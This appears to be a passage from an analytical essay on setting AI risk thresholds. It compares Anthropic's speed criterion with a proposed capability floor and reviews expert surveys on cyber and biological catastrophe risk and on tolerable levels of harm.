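Even with these assumptions, equal totals don't make the two rules equivalent. A company that progressed at four times its normal pace for a whole year would gain three extra years of progress. It would meet Anthropic's condition on speed but never reach the proposed floor. A company that crossed the floor by progressing at five times its normal pace for three months, then at its normal pace for nine, would make 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 years of progress in one year, which is a doubling. Crossing the floor would thus normally mean having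 met Anthropic's condition on speed too. The proposed rule can serve as a common floor because it is the less demanding of the two, and Anthropic could keep its stricter threshold.

The two rules lead to opposite conclusions about Mythos Preview, the only model to which Anterola and colleagues applied the calculation. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5, which the company had released 134 days earlier. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the 16.4 of the baseline period. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the model had not crossed the floor, which would have required a score of about 175. On speed alone, however, the same figures exceed the factor of 2 in Anthropic's criterion, and would have met it seven months before the company announced that it had been met. Anthropic also requires a plausible link to automation, and a comparison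 of two models is a noisy measure of a trend.

### How far experts differ on the facts

Better estimates of harm would have to come largely from experts, whose estimates vary widely with the question and with who answers it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The survey treated weapons and cyberattacks as a single category and defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Experts who rated this category put the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe through it by 2030 at 21 per cent on average, or 12 per cent if practical and cost-effective precautions were taken.

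The average of 21 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. This interval describes uncertainty about the average, not how far individual experts disagreed. The average would still have been 21 per cent if half the experts had answered 2 per cent and half 40 per cent.

The definition of catastrophe can also be read in different ways. On Anterola and colleagues' central estimate, public access to one very capable model would add $100 billion of harm in about 18 months. Experts who counted losses from many small crimes and expected such access should therefore have put the chance far above 21 per cent, unless they thought the estimate much too high. Those who had a single disaster in mind were answering a different question. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but these used a much stricter definition,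 such as 800 million deaths, so the gap between those estimates and the experts' 21 per cent doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree.

Estimates were lower for a narrower question about biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

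Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of prediction, generally expected less catastrophic biological risk than biorisk experts did. The groups were closest on natural pathogens, with medians of 1 per cent for the superforecasters and 0.85 per cent for the experts. This may be because both groups could consult the long history of natural epidemics.

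New evidence can bring forecasts closer together. The organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affected people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After respondents learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, the range of their estimates of biological risk narrowed notably, and most estimates fell slightly. Some of the narrowing may reflect a wish not to stand out from the other respondents, rather than the trial results.

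The forecasters also expected that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement in skills, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. A company that assumed that risk rises in proportion to skills would set a much stricter threshold than one that accepted this forecast.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests using Bayesian networks, which are models of linked probabilities, to update such estimates as new evidence arrives. The paper illustrates the method with phishing but does not set a threshold.

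Shared evidence can widen a disagreement before narrowing it. Suppose one government sees a 5 per cent chance that a model is seriously dangerous and another sees 30 per cent. A trial then gives a result that is four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't. The governments should raise their estimates to 17 and 63 per cent, which widens the gap between them. After three independent trials with the same result, they would be at 77 and 96 per cent. The gap would then be smaller than at the start, but biology has few such trials.

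### How much risk experts would accept

Governments that agreed on all the facts could still choose different thresholds, because they might tolerate different amounts of harm. The table uses Anterola and colleagues' three estimates of added cyber harm under public access to show how much of that exposure a government could allow at different levels of tolerance.

| Tolerated added harm per year | Estimated harm $13.6 billion | Estimated harm $67.9 billion | Estimated harm $135.8 billion |
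|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| $1 billion | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| $10 billion | 74% | 15% | 7.4% |

Values vary along a row because of disagreement about facts and down a column because of disagreement about tolerable risk. A government that tolerates $1 billion and accepts the lowest estimate would allow 7.4 per cent, as would one that tolerates $10 billion and accepts the highest estimate. They could sign the same rule while disagreeing about both the danger and how much of it to accept, and new evidence about cybercrime might then lead them to favour different thresholds.

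The biological forecasts show that the choice of standard matters as well as the number. If the annual risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people rises from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, the average number of deaths rises by 1,200 a year. In a population of eight billion, that adds about 0.15 in a million to each person's annual risk, well below the one in a million that the British nuclear regulator considers broadly acceptable for a member of the public. But California's law counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths as a catastrophe. An official who considered only each person's risk might therefore accept an increase that another, whose priority was preventing mass deaths, would reject. The true average could be much higher, because the forecast was for more than 100,000 deaths, but the officials could disagree even if they knew it exactly.

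Expert surveys show broad agreement on safety practices and much less on how to choose a tolerable level of risk. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what leading AI laboratories should do, and 51 replied. On average, they agreed with every statement. Ninety-eight per cent supported practices such as assessing risks before deployment and commissioning outside audits, but someone can support an assessment without saying what result would be unacceptable.

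A year later, in autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Respondents strongly supported thresholds that outsiders could verify (1.56) and that governments could enforce (1.46). They also wanted thresholds that match across countries (1.14) and a level above which risk would be unacceptable (1.25).

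Respondents had no clear favourite among the ways to set a tolerable level of risk. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Using the risks that people accept in everyday activities scored −0.02. These methods could produce very different thresholds. A limit borrowed from aviation might be extremely strict, while cost-benefit analysis could permit a large risk if the expected benefits were larger. The survey did not ask respondents how many deaths or how much damage they would accept, so its evidence on tolerable risk is indirect. Schuett and colleagues also warn that their questions may have suggested that thresholds were desirable.

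Some of the disagreement was between sectors. Respondents in the private sector slightly opposed using compute to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else favoured it (0.79). This difference could reflect commercial interests, different technical knowledge or both.

Respondents were also undecided about a strict rule against deploying models that exceed a risk threshold (0.00), though they strongly agreed that the company should examine such models further before deployment (1.49). Schuett and colleagues attribute the indecision mainly to unreliable estimates of risk. Feasibility was apparently not the obstacle, since *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites another survey in which almost 97 per cent of experts thought companies could technically halt development or deployment as soon as a model crossed a threshold.
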